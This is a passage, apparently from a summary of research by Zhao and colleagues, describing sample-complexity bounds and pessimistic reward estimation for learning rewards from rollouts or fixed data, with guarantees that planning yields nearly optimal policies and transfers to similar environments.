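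With rollouts, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the task. With fixed data, it also grows with the mismatch between the states in the data and those the chosen policy visits. Zhao and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that both of their algorithms are close to optimal.

Both algorithms are pessimistic about the reward where data is scarce, so with high probability their estimate never exceeds the true reward. If the estimate is also accurate along the path of a nearly optimal policy, planning with it gives a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward. Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantees to a new environment if it is similar enough to the original.
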